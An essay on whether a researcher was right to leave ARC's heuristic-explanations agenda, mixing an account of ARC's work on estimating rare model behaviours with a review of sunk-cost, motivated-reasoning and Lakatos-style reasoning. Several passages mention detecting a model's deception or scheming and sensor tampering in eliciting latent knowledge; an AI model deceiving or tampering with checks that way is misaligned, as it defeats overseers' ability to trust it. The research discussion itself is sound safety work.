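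They proved that for networks of a fixed depth with n units in each layer, their method could reach a given small error about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers only certain kinds of network, but they also tested the method on a more common kind, with 256 units in each layer. It beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

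The method was especially good at estimating rare events. Using about as much computing as 5,695 random runs, it kept the typical error below 30% for events as rare as one in 570,000. This is a clear advance on the 2024 experiments, but for untrained networks, which are easier. They contain no learned behaviour to explain and no deception to find. Wu and colleagues call trained networks a key challenge. They used their estimates to train a very small network, which worked, but slightly less efficiently than the usual method. By the end of 2025, ARC had reported only partial progress on trained networks, using a two-layer network in which only the second layer was trained.

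After returning to ARC, Christiano also answered Matolcsi's objections. He agreed that ARC's earlier position on empirical regularities had been worrying. In 2025 ARC thought it might have to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the value of a queen in chess, which left it open to Matolcsi's objection. It now aims to explain everything inside a purely computational system. Only facts about outside data can go unexplained, and ARC will prefer the simplest ones that account for the model's behaviour. For example, it could accept without explanation that "Obama" follows "Barack", because that is a simple fact. The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would look for an explanation made of simpler facts.

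Matolcsi had also asked how ARC would decide what to explain with limited computing power. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. A program looking for explanations could waste its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory and never check for deception. Christiano replied that ARC now wants a single explanation of everything the model has learned, built up as the model trains, so ARC no longer needs to divide its effort between separate questions. He admitted that a similar problem remains when ARC chooses which facts about the outside world to include.

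These are clearer answers than Matolcsi received at ARC, but they are still plans. Christiano says the plans make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. He considers this an improvement because ARC will succeed or fail sooner.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made less progress on some of the other problems. Anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner". In the personal overview ARC published in 2026, an ARC researcher says he cannot begin to explain how anomaly detection would work. He doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though some of his colleagues are still optimistic. He also says ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify the structure in a network and use it to improve an estimate. ARC has answered some of Matolcsi's objections in theory and set others aside, but it has not yet tested its main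 answers on the kind of model he was worried about.

### Whether leaving was a mistake

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the person who made it could not have known the outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked participants to rate the thinking behind decisions, many of them medical. Participants gave higher ratings when the result was good, even though the decision-maker had known the same things in either case.

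Matolcsi's decision to leave ARC should be judged by what he knew at the time and what he could have found out. Neither ARC's later progress nor its eventual failure could prove whether he was right to go. If an agenda has a 10% chance of success, some people who leave it for good reasons will later see it succeed.

The best argument that Matolcsi left too early is that ARC's work soon suited him much better. In 2025 the team began producing specific mathematical problems with answers that anyone could check. A mathematician could work on them without understanding or believing the whole plan. One of ARC's researchers wrote that the team made faster progress that year than at any time since he first worked there in 2022. If Matolcsi had stayed a few more months, he might have found the kind of problem he had been missing.

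Nothing in his account suggests that he could have predicted this. He could have asked his colleagues whether they expected a more testable goal soon. A convincing yes would have been a good reason to wait, though it would not have shown that they needed him. Six people wrote the 2026 paper without him, and nobody knows whether he would have made their work faster or better.

Later events can still help us judge his decision if they reveal what was true when he made it. Matolcsi worried that he had failed to understand sound answers to his questions. Christiano has since said that ARC did not really have a clear view in 2025 on how to divide the effort of explanation. On that question, at least, Matolcsi had not missed the answer in 2024, and he had little to gain by asking it for another seven months.

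## Sunk costs and escalation of commitment

Matolcsi had spent eight months at ARC by the time he thinks he should have quit. Those months were a sunk cost, which is time, money or effort that no later choice can recover. According to Heath (1995), a basic principle of economics is to decide "on the margin", which means comparing the future costs and benefits of each option. Past costs don't affect the comparison because they are the same for every option.

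The sunk cost error is to treat a past cost that can't be recovered as a reason in itself to continue. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) quote a US senator who made this error in 1981, when Congress was reviewing funding for an unfinished waterway. He said that ending a project that had already cost $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars", an argument that would apply even if no ship would ever use the waterway.

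The sunk cost fallacy is one cause of escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. People also escalate for other reasons, some of them good, so a researcher who continues with a struggling agenda may not be committing the fallacy.

### Two years into a theory

Suppose Dora has spent two years on a mathematical theory. When she began, she gave it a 50% chance of being sound. If it was sound, she had an 80% chance of proving a certain theorem within two years, and if it wasn't, she had no chance. She has not proved the theorem. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the theory is sound is now

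(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6.

If the theory is sound, one more year of work will complete it and do 60 units of good, so staying for the year would do 10 units of good on average. In another job she would do 15 units in the same year, so she should leave. If she stays to avoid wasting the two years she has already worked on the theory, she makes the sunk cost error and does 5 fewer units of good on average.

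Dora would be right to stay if the theory needed only six more months. She could finish it, for an expected 10 units, and spend the rest of the year in the other job, for 7.5, which makes 17.5 units against 15 if she left now. A newcomer with the same opinion of the theory shouldn't start it, because that would mean giving up two and a half years of other work, worth 37.5 units, for the same expected 10. Dora should stay because only six months of work remain, and that reason would be just as good if she had given up nothing in the first two years.

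Her skills matter as well. If she would have to learn a new field in the other job, she might do only 8 units of good there in the first year, and it would be better to stay and do 10. But skills often transfer. If the other job needs the mathematics she has just learned, she might do 20 units there, and her two years on the theory would be a reason to leave it.

She has also learned something about the theory itself, but the figure of 1/6 already includes that information, so she would be counting it twice if she gave "I have learned so much" as a further reason to stay. In this case, what she learned is evidence against the theory. If she had proved the theorem, she would know the theory was sound, and a year spent completing it would be worth the full 60 units.

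Dora can tell these reasons from the sunk-cost error by imagining that somebody else did the two years of work and gave her the notes, the skills and the half-finished proofs for free. If she would take up the project on those terms, she has a reason to continue. Otherwise, her only argument for continuing is that she has already spent two years on it.

### The classic experiments

The best-known evidence that people make the sunk-cost error comes from an experiment at Ohio University's theatre. Arkes and Blumer randomly charged the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket either the normal price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. They left out six people who had come as couples and counted how many tickets each of the others used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had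 paid $8. Because the prices were assigned at random, the difference can't be explained by keener theatregoers choosing to pay more.

This is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the differences only just passed a lenient test of statistical significance. By comparison, Olivola's (2018) eight online sunk-cost experiments had at least 150 people in each condition. People who saved $7 went to the plays about as often as people who saved $2, although they had paid much less and so had less money to waste. The three groups' attendance did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

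Arkes and Blumer found a far larger effect when they asked students to imagine running an airline. In one version, the company has put $10 million into developing a plane that radar can't detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival starts selling a plane that does the same thing and is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the money. In the other version, the company has spent nothing, and an employee suggests using $1 million to build such a plane. Only 10 of 60 students agreed.

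The $1 million price may have made the plane sound bad, so Arkes and Blumer repeated the second version with $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But the plane then cost ten times as much to build, whereas the students with the partly built plane had only a tenth of the cost still to pay. As Dora's case shows, a lower remaining cost is a good reason to finish something. Both comparisons are imperfect, but the gap between 85% and 17% is so large that these differences probably don't account for all of it.

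Another of Arkes and Blumer's questions has a more serious flaw. They asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and then found that both were on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan, and Arkes and Blumer concluded that the larger sunk cost had swayed them. They then asked other students to choose between the same two trips as a prize from a radio station, with no money spent on either. Of these 86 students, 44 chose Michigan, almost the same proportion. Perhaps people assume that the more expensive trip is better, even when told that they would enjoy the cheaper one more.

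That matters for the often-repeated finding that training in economics does not protect against the error. Arkes and Blumer put the ski question to 61 economics students who had met the idea of sunk costs in lectures and in their textbook that term. About a third chose Michigan, as did about a third of psychology students, whether or not they had taken an economics course. If the ski question doesn't measure the sunk cost error, this result is little evidence about whether a researcher who has read about the error will avoid it.

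A question about two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, avoids this problem. The student can eat only one and has to throw the other away. Most students had no preference, as they should, but 21 chose to eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one. Choosing the $5 dinner did the students no harm, but it suggests that some people dislike waste enough to let a past price decide between otherwise equal options.

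Arkes and Blumer think the main cause of the sunk cost effect is a dislike of appearing wasteful. They tested this with a story about a printing company that can buy a bankrupt competitor's press for $10,000. The press is 50% faster than the company's own and costs about half as much to run. When the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students bought the press. When it had just spent the $200,000 on a new press of its own, only 43 of 81 did. The competitor's press was better than the company's own by the same proportion in both cases, but in the second, buying it made the earlier purchase look foolish. A researcher might turn down a better method for the same reason, if adopting it would make her last two years of work look unnecessary.

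### Responsibility and the wish to recover a loss

People seem to find it harder to abandon a failing project if they chose it. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students role-play an investment decision, varying whether they were personally responsible for an earlier decision and whether it had turned out well or badly. Students who felt responsible for a failure then put more money into the same option than students whose choice had succeeded. If they were simply learning from results, one would expect them to put in less.

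Arkes and Blumer found only mixed support for this. When the plane story was about somebody else's company, 37 of 58 students (64%) still wanted to finish the plane, compared with 85% when students imagined themselves as the company's president. So a researcher who asks a friend what to do may get somewhat more detached advice, but the friend may also hate to see a nearly finished project abandoned.

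If Staw is right, the people most at risk are those who designed an agenda or persuaded others to join it. Matolcsi had done neither. He was responsible for accepting the job and staying in it, but Christiano and Xu designed the plan he doubted.

Another explanation comes from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In it, each additional dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Arkes and Blumer, following the economist Richard Thaler, apply the theory to two friends with tickets for a football game on the night of a blizzard. One got his ticket free and the other paid $12.

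Suppose that losing x dollars causes √x units of displeasure, that going out in the storm is as bad as losing $4, and that the game gives 2 units of pleasure. For the friend with the free ticket, the storm causes √4 = 2 units of displeasure, which cancels the pleasure of the game, so he doesn't care whether he goes. The friend who paid is already $12 down. If he stays at home, he feels √12, or about 3.5, units of displeasure. If he goes, the storm raises his loss to the equivalent of $16, or √16 = 4 units of displeasure, but the game gives him back 2. That leaves him at −2, which is better than −3.5, so he goes. He feels the storm less than his friend does because he adds it to a loss he already has.

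A researcher who thinks of two wasted years as one large loss may feel that another three months would hardly add to it, while a single success would redeem the whole period. If she counted those three months separately, as time she could spend on something else, they would seem a much bigger loss.

A researcher who honestly gives her agenda a 5% chance of success could still be staying because of what she has already put into it. Arkes and Blumer found that past spending can inflate such estimates. Students with a half-built plane gave it a 41% chance of success on average, compared with 34% among students who had spent nothing. But in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel gave some participants the exact probability of success, which left little room to inflate it, and past spending still made them more willing to continue.

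### Inventors who carried on after experts told them to stop

Independent inventors are a reasonable comparison for researchers, since they work for months or years on an idea of their own that will probably fail. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, surveyed inventors whom experts had advised to give up. After the advice, 29% kept spending money on the invention and 51% kept spending time on it. Inventors who had spent more before the advice also spent more after it, and one who had already put in $10,000 would typically put in another $10,000. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists.

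A Canadian programme gave inventors good advice on whether to keep working on their ideas. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) describes the process. For a fee of about US$185 in 1995, an analyst spent five to seven hours comparing the idea with earlier ones and rating it on 37 points, then defended the verdict before colleagues. By then the average inventor had spent about C$6,600 on research and development. Between 1989 and 1993 the analysts advised against further work on 411 of the ideas in the paper's sample, and 15 of these (about 4%) ever earned any money from sales, compared with 45 of the 148 ideas they rated more favourably (about 30%).

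In a later sample, from 1994 to 2001, about 7% of the ideas that the analysts advised against reached the market. That figure includes inventors who took the advice and gave up, so the rate among those who persisted must have been higher. But if about half persisted, as in the survey, no more than about 14% of them can have reached the market. Most of those who did lost money. Among ideas that the analysts had called doubtful, the median return was −28.5%. Some of the abandoned ideas might also have succeeded if pursued, in which case the advice was partly self-fulfilling.

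These inventors mostly persisted with bad projects, but it is harder to show that past spending was the reason, because their earlier costs were not assigned at random. Those who had spent $10,000 may have been richer than those who had spent $1,000, or may have been working on inventions that were more expensive at every stage. Some may have knowingly gambled on a very large return. *The Return to Independent Invention* (Åstebro, 2003) reports that, of 75 inventions that reached the market, 60% lost money, while six returned more than 1,400%. Christiano's case for ARC is similar.

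Adomdza (2004), in *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, also studied inventors who had sought advice from a Canadian agency, and found that the longer they had worked on an invention, the more they discounted the advice to stop. They may have been making the sunk cost error, or they may have been relying on what they had learned from the work. An inventor who has spent three years on a device knows things about it that an analyst can't learn in seven hours, which gives her some reason to trust her own judgement more. If she discounts the advice for that reason, she isn't making the sunk cost error, although she may still be wrong.

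### When past costs are a good guide

The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argued in 2010 that people who appear to honour sunk costs may be acting rationally, for reasons of reputation, information or limited resources. In each case the past cost has a future effect, which the researcher should count.

Staying can protect a researcher's reputation for finishing things. If Dora has already dropped two projects, dropping a third may make it hard for her to find collaborators or a funder, and avoiding that could be worth more than the 5 units she would lose by staying a year. This reason to stay is strongest when other people can see that she gave up but can't see why. It is much weaker if she can publish a clear account of what went wrong, or if the people she wants to work with think well of someone who changes her mind. Matolcsi's reputation does not seem to have suffered much, since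 he had two job offers and ARC recommended his criticisms to its readers.

Past effort can also be evidence that success is near. Arkes and Blumer discuss someone who has waited a long time for a bus and wonders whether to take a taxi. If the bus is certain to come, it makes sense to keep waiting, because it gets closer every minute. But a long wait is also a sign that no bus is coming if the service might have stopped for the night.

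Failed attempts can make a research agenda less likely to succeed overall but the next attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a key is in one of ten boxes and a 50% chance that it is in none of them. After someone has opened eight empty boxes, the chance that the key is in either remaining box has fallen from 50% to 17%, but the chance that it is in the next box has risen from 5% to 8%. A researcher with a short, complete list of possible approaches may be in this position, and she can reasonably try the last two even though she has become more pessimistic about the agenda. If she can always think of another approach, the list never gets shorter, and each failure makes the next attempt look worse.

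Limited resources can justify continuing, because a researcher who has used most of her time may have no better use for the rest. A doctoral student with ten months of funding can't start a new three-year project, so she may be right to write up a thesis she no longer believes in. This reason doesn't apply if someone else will pay her to start again.

These arguments make the error hard to diagnose from outside. A colleague who sees Dora carry on for a third year can't tell whether she is protecting her reputation, trying the last box, or refusing to admit that two years went to waste. Dora can find out more easily by asking herself what she expects to gain by continuing.

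### How much of this applies to years of research

Sunk costs are less firmly established as a cause of bad decisions than many people believe. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in an investment decisions*, judge the field and laboratory evidence to be inconclusive.

The experiments also make the decision unrealistically clear. The students who read about the plane knew that a rival had built a better one. A researcher rarely gets such definite news and can usually find some reason to think her agenda has not failed yet. This might make her more prone to escalation than the students were, because she never has to choose between stopping and knowingly wasting her time. But it also means she is more often right to continue.

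Most of the experiments concern money, but researchers mainly spend time. In *Sunk-Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project*, Perignat and Fleming (2022) cite psychological research that people are less likely to continue a failing project because of time already spent than because of money. If so, the laboratory figures exaggerate the danger for someone like Matolcsi. Adomdza's findings on inventors suggest otherwise, though the inventors' reluctance to listen may have been due as much to their knowledge as to the hours they had put in.

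Perignat and Fleming, who interviewed 19 chemists in universities and drug companies, believe that the bias is common in science too. Their examples include Albert Einstein, who worked for 25 years on a unified theory of physics without success, and Linus Pauling, who spent decades trying to show that large doses of vitamins cure cancer. These cases show that very able scientists can persist with a failing idea for a long time, but not that they persist because of the years already spent. Einstein may have stayed with his theory because he still believed in it and disliked the alternative, quantum theory. One of the chemists gave a simpler explanation, that scientists find it hard to let go of their projects because they love them.

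The theatregoers' behaviour suggests that a single payment stops influencing people within about half a year. But a researcher adds to her sunk costs every month, so if past investment were the main thing keeping her, leaving should get harder the longer she stayed.

Matolcsi's account doesn't fit this pattern very well. He was already staying despite his doubts when he had invested almost nothing, and he blames the later months mostly on fear and partly on motivated reasoning. People can't always tell what is influencing them, so sunk costs may have affected him without his noticing.

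## Motivated reasoning about how the work will help

Matolcsi's first reason for staying at ARC was that either he or his colleagues would win the argument about its agenda. He thinks this reason was fairly reasonable at first, but also "already in large part motivated reasoning". Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence and arguments to reach a conclusion one wants.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that people believe what they want to only if they can build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for facts and rules that support the belief, and sometimes combine these into new theories. They feel objective because they don't notice that the search is one-sided. If they had wanted to believe the opposite, they might have found equally good reasons for it.

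In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risk as serious. Men showed no such difference. In a later experiment, people who disliked a study's conclusion found fewer strengths in its methods, even though they had read it carefully enough to tell the stronger parts from the weaker ones.

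Kunda acknowledges a weakness in many experiments of this kind. People who want different things often start with different beliefs, and it is reasonable to be more critical of a study that contradicts what one already has grounds to believe. The caffeine experiment is harder to explain by prior beliefs, since men and women presumably held similar ones about caffeine.

Kunda's account fits an odd feature of Matolcsi's case. He never came to believe that ARC's agenda was likely to work, although that would have been the most comfortable justification for staying. Perhaps he knew the objections too well. He could much more easily justify staying a little longer, because he only had to think that something might soon change.

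### Why a theory of change is easy to defend

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes three major challenges in ARC's plan at the time. ARC had to turn the informal idea of an explanation into a formal one, find sufficiently specific explanations for important behaviour, and check whether a particular instance of the behaviour happened for the reason the explanation gave. The post predicts significant progress on the first and third within six months, but offers "no simple intuitive story" for why the second should be feasible.

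That was a candid description of the plan's weakest point. But a researcher who wanted to keep believing in a plan like this could easily do so, partly because it has so many steps. Suppose a plan depends on six steps, each with an independent 70% chance of working. The whole plan has only a 12% chance, but someone who considers the steps one at a time will find each of them likely and may conclude that the plan is likely to work.

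A long plan is also hard to refute. If there are three possible methods for each of the six steps, there are 3⁶ = 729 versions of the plan. An experiment that rules out one method leaves 486. A researcher can truthfully say that two-thirds of the versions have not been ruled out, even if none of them is likely to work. The most important result, whether the work makes a powerful AI system safe, may be years away, so nothing that happens next month can contradict the plan as a whole.

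Vague language makes motivated reasoning easier. Kunda describes a study in which people were more likely to rate themselves above average on traits that could mean several things, such as "sensitive", perhaps because each person could choose the meaning that suited them. The effect shrank when the researchers gave people a specific definition. "Useful for alignment" is at least as flexible as "sensitive", so researchers may choose a meaning that fits their own work.

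Replacing a failed step is often right, which makes it hard to tell when a researcher is doing it to protect the plan. Matolcsi objected in 2025 that ARC had no good way to decide which facts about a model needed explaining. A defender of the agenda replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Developers reward good predictions, and training determines which facts the model memorises and which it derives from a general rule, without anyone deciding in advance. The defender argued that a well-designed search for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi answered that the search would be harder, because it would have to explain any scheming by the model, even if the scheming didn't affect the model's performance, without wasting effort on everything else that didn't affect it.

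By 2026 ARC was planning to build a single explanation of everything a model had learned, which made much of this exchange obsolete. An outsider could not tell from the change of plan alone whether the researchers had found a better idea or avoided a difficult question.

### Why Matolcsi's reason could not fail

Matolcsi had good reasons to be patient when he joined. He was new, and his colleagues had thought about the agenda for much longer. If they convinced him, he could work on it wholeheartedly. If he refuted it, several talented people could spend the following years on something better. Either result would have been worth a few months of his time.

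But there was a third possibility, which was that his colleagues would not convince him and he would not convince them. Suppose he had given each of the three outcomes an equal chance at the start, and had thought that if either side was ever going to win the argument, there was an 80% chance of it happening within six months. After six months without a winner, the chance that neither side would ever win would have been

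(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.2) = 71%.

If he ignored the third possibility, he was in effect giving it a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no amount of evidence can raise a probability from zero. He could then conclude from six months of circular argument only that the answer was taking longer than he had expected. His reason for staying was therefore unfalsifiable as he held it. He had set no date by which one side had to win, so a month without progress meant only that he needed another month, never that he should leave.

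Matolcsi's hope of refuting the agenda was also hard to fulfil because he often could not find out exactly what it claimed. When friends asked him what a heuristic argument was, or what it meant for one to explain a behaviour, he had no answer. This vagueness, which had also stopped his colleagues from convincing him, meant that he could object to a particular method but not to the hope that someone would find a better one.

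Even a good objection would free ARC's staff for other work only if they accepted it and gave up the agenda. An ARC researcher later accepted one of Matolcsi's objections, but this gave the team more work to do on the agenda and did not free anyone to leave it.

Matolcsi kept asking the same three questions, which should have told him that his reason for staying no longer held. When two people are making progress in an argument, the objections change, because answering one leads to another.

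He could also have used the public account of ARC's plans, which he had volunteered to write, as a test. He could have decided to leave in the spring unless Christiano and Xu had by then accepted either his description of the plans or one of his objections. Instead he treated each failed attempt as a reason to postpone the writing.

One reader of *If you don’t believe in your work, consider looking for other options* had noticed that when they strongly felt like quitting something but found a reason to stay a little longer, staying usually turned out to be wrong. Selective memory may partly explain this, since people who stay and are glad they did can easily forget that they wanted to leave.

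The reason may still have been a good one in October 2023. An argument can be sound even if the person making it very much wants it to be, but that person will probably be slow to notice when it stops being sound.

### When the goal becomes "something useful"

A researcher who stops believing in an agenda's main goal may say the work will produce something useful anyway. This is often true and nearly always more likely than success at the original goal, so it can feel like a stronger reason to continue.

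Suppose a team thinks its plan has a 10% chance of doing 1,000 units of good, which gives it an expected value of 100 units. After a bad year, the team lowers that chance to 0.1% but thinks there is a 50% chance of a by-product worth 10 units. Its justification for the work is now more likely to prove right, at 50% rather than 10%, but the work's expected value has fallen to about 6 units, 5 from the by-product and 1 from the original plan.

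Six units might still be better than anything else the team could do. But the team should now compare itself with people who aim for such results directly and may be better at producing them. Matolcsi takes a similar view of ARC. He thinks that if its large plan fails, people should give the team credit for having had a plan at all, and then judge its results by the standards of ordinary interpretability research. It would be a mistake to value the work by the importance of the original plan while judging its success by the modest standard that suits a by-product.

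The ARC researcher who eventually gave ground to Matolcsi on empirical regularities had first offered a better defence. The researcher thought the best case for the agenda rested on an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that ARC could convincingly apply to neural networks. This framework would probably be useful for the same reason that a complete understanding of how networks work would be, even if nobody could yet list the uses. The case did not depend on ARC's two planned uses for explanations, anomaly detection and low probability estimation, or on something good turning up along the way. Those two uses would still help to show that the idea worked and to refine ARC's plans, but ARC could revise them.

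This is a reasonable way to defend basic research. It also commits ARC to more than hoping for a by-product would, because people could eventually check whether the framework existed and whether it worked on neural networks. The researcher did not minimise the objections, and said that ARC's top priority should be to find concrete points of disagreement and test them.

Matolcsi agreed that such a framework would be exciting but doubted that ARC could make much use of it without dealing with empirical regularities.

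The only application the researcher could offer in reply was estimating how often a model caused a catastrophe, given exact mathematical definitions of the inputs and the catastrophe. The researcher thought ARC would have to separate what was relevant to the catastrophes from everything else the model had learned from real data, and even then might need empirical regularities to explain them. The researcher also thought that requiring exact definitions would limit the method's usefulness.

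So although the intermediate goal was a better justification than "something useful will fall out", it did not avoid Matolcsi's main objection. The researcher admitted this publicly. Someone who only wanted a reason to continue would probably have produced another justification.

### Turning away from hard problems

Some critics think rationalisation is common in AI safety research. Wentworth (2024) argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most researchers in the field work on problems they can make progress on, whether or not solving them would prevent a catastrophe. He compares them to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

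He thinks the main cause is selection. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people would use to check. She correctly realises she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob chooses an easier problem, gets results and keeps his funding. If this happens often enough, most of the people left will be working on easy problems, even if nobody has reasoned badly.

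Wentworth's other explanation is closer to motivated reasoning. Carol, who is also working on latent knowledge, wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors. Within seconds she sees that she has no idea where to start and goes back to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by adding an assumption that removes the difficulty, saying that the easier version is still useful progress, or hoping that future AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't consider whether her work is useful, because the people around her act as if it is.

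Wentworth says people like Carol will always find a rationalisation, and that anyone who argues them out of one will soon hear another. Kunda's evidence suggests this is too strong, because people in the experiments she reviewed often accepted strong arguments for conclusions they disliked. Wentworth's claim is also hard to test, because any defence Carol offers can count as another rationalisation. He admits he is being unfair to the researchers he describes, and links to other posts for the arguments about their actual work. He also accepts that selection would favour easy problems even if those were the right ones to study.

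Matolcsi resembles Alice more than Carol in that he didn't avoid the basic questions about ARC's agenda, but unlike Alice, he stayed. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics PhD, because he thinks they are more likely to see where to start. ARC already looked for people with strong theoretical backgrounds, and at least one of them still got stuck.

### Justifying work by its consequences

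Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that safety researchers at the leading AI companies helped make AI much more powerful while telling themselves they were making it safer. He includes himself in this criticism. He thinks they could do this because they justified their work by its expected consequences. There are so many ways the future could go, or the past could have gone without them, that a researcher can usually find one in which the work helps.

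One of Ngo's examples is the argument about overhangs. An overhang is a build-up of unused potential for progress, such as computing power that nobody has fully used yet. If someone suddenly exploited it, AI might improve dangerously fast, so some researchers argued for faster progress now to make later progress more gradual. Ngo says people made this argument for whatever they wanted to speed up, and assumed something else would limit progress later. As safety researchers found reasons to speed up one input after another, fewer inputs were left to limit progress.

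His other main example involves Christiano, who worked at OpenAI before founding ARC. Christiano and others at OpenAI trained language models on people's ratings of their answers. They saw this as a first step towards scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, argued for building larger models partly because safety researchers needed them. In Ngo's account, which he admits is simplified, people justified each project by the next one in the chain and stopped asking whether any of it would solve the original problem. Ngo is somewhat worried that something similar could happen with Christiano's current work on explanations, but says he hasn't examined it closely enough to be confident.

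The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied that they would probably have made the same choices as Christiano. They would change course if those choices had made things worse, but they didn't think Ngo had shown this. They said some of the work had made AI more commercially useful but might also have made it safer than it would otherwise have been, and Ngo had not compared the two effects. They also defended working on simple methods first, because researchers who skip them can't tell whether a more complicated method adds anything. This is also a good answer to Wentworth, since an easy problem may be a necessary step towards a hard one.

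Ngo answered that nobody could reliably make the comparison. He objected to how people had reasoned, whatever the final effect. Another commenter pointed out that this objection still needed evidence. To show that people were rationalising, Ngo would have to show either that an honest weighing of the pros and cons went against them, or that their arguments were too weak or inconsistent to be a sincere attempt at such a weighing. Ngo agreed, and said he did not feel able to show the first.

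He proposed that the field treat arguments about hard-to-check alternatives as rationalisations unless the person making them had shown a lot of integrity, for example by openly criticising an employer. The commenter thought this would rule out too many good plans, and preferred to let people reason about alternatives as well as they could.

The commenter is right that researchers need such arguments. To decide whether to stay, a researcher has to estimate her Δp, which means guessing what would happen without her. If she leaves, she has to make the same kind of guess about her next job. Dismissing these guesses as rationalisations would count against leaving as much as staying.

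But Ngo also makes the more practical suggestion that researchers say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and later either admit that those beliefs were wrong or say openly that their reasons have changed. He did some of this himself in the discussion, withdrawing an accusation against Amodei after readers gave him new information. When another reader told him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic safety researcher, had praised one of OpenAI's papers on learning from human ratings, Ngo said this moved him towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet at the time.

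### Honest revision and rationalisation

A researcher's new reasons for staying on an agenda may be no better than the old ones. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such changes in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). When a prediction fails, scientists rarely give up their theory's central claims. They change a surrounding assumption instead, and Lakatos thought they were often right to. He called a research programme progressive if such changes led to new predictions and some of these came true, and degenerating if its supporters only explained away each failure after it happened.

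In the 1840s astronomers knew that the planet Uranus did not move quite as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. His assumption rescued the theory, but it was risky, because the astronomers might have found nothing there.

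A researcher can also ask whether a revised theory of change rules out more outcomes than the old one or fewer. "Something useful will fall out" rules out almost nothing, since any group of able people will probably produce something useful in a few years. Matolcsi's reason for staying never ruled anything out, because it had no date. Since 2025, ARC's goal has been to estimate a network's average output at least as well as sampling does. That rules out much more, because anyone can compare the two methods on a given network.

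ARC's later decision to explain everything inside a purely computational system also passes this test. When ARC still allowed exceptions, it could have dismissed almost any failure as one of them. Christiano says that if ARC fails now, it won't be able to blame empirical regularities.

ARC's conjecture still leaves some room for excuses, because it says that every network has a good enough explanation, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. When a version of ARC's method lost to sampling on eight-layer networks, that was evidence against the method but not against the conjecture. ARC's researchers could keep looking for better methods for a long time without having to say that the conjecture was wrong.

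Weakening a claim about how the work will help can be an honest revision. If a doctor finds that a drug helps only children, she should stop predicting that it will help adults, and she should also stop counting the benefit to adults. Likewise, a researcher who gives up her agenda's main goal should lower her estimate of what the work is worth. If she makes the claim easier to satisfy but still speaks of the work as if it could prevent a catastrophe, she is probably rationalising.

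It also helps to decide what would count as failure before seeing the evidence. Kunda describes experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people reasoned with less bias when they expected to have to justify their judgements to others, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence.

A plan can pass the test and still fail. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unknown planet. This revision was as honest as his first, but it was wrong. Nobody ever found the planet, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit without one.

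The test also doesn't establish when a researcher should leave. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos gave no time limit. A degenerating programme can recover, so if it is reasonable to wait for a recovery, it seems just as reasonable to wait a little longer. Lakatos accepted that scientists could rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they did not deny its poor record, but he thought journals and funders could reasonably refuse to publish or fund them.

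There is a good reason not to set a fixed deadline for giving up on a research idea. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of all elements were whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight, about 35.5 times that of hydrogen, seemed to refute him. About a century later, long after any reasonable deadline would have passed, physicists discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, which explained the fractional weight.

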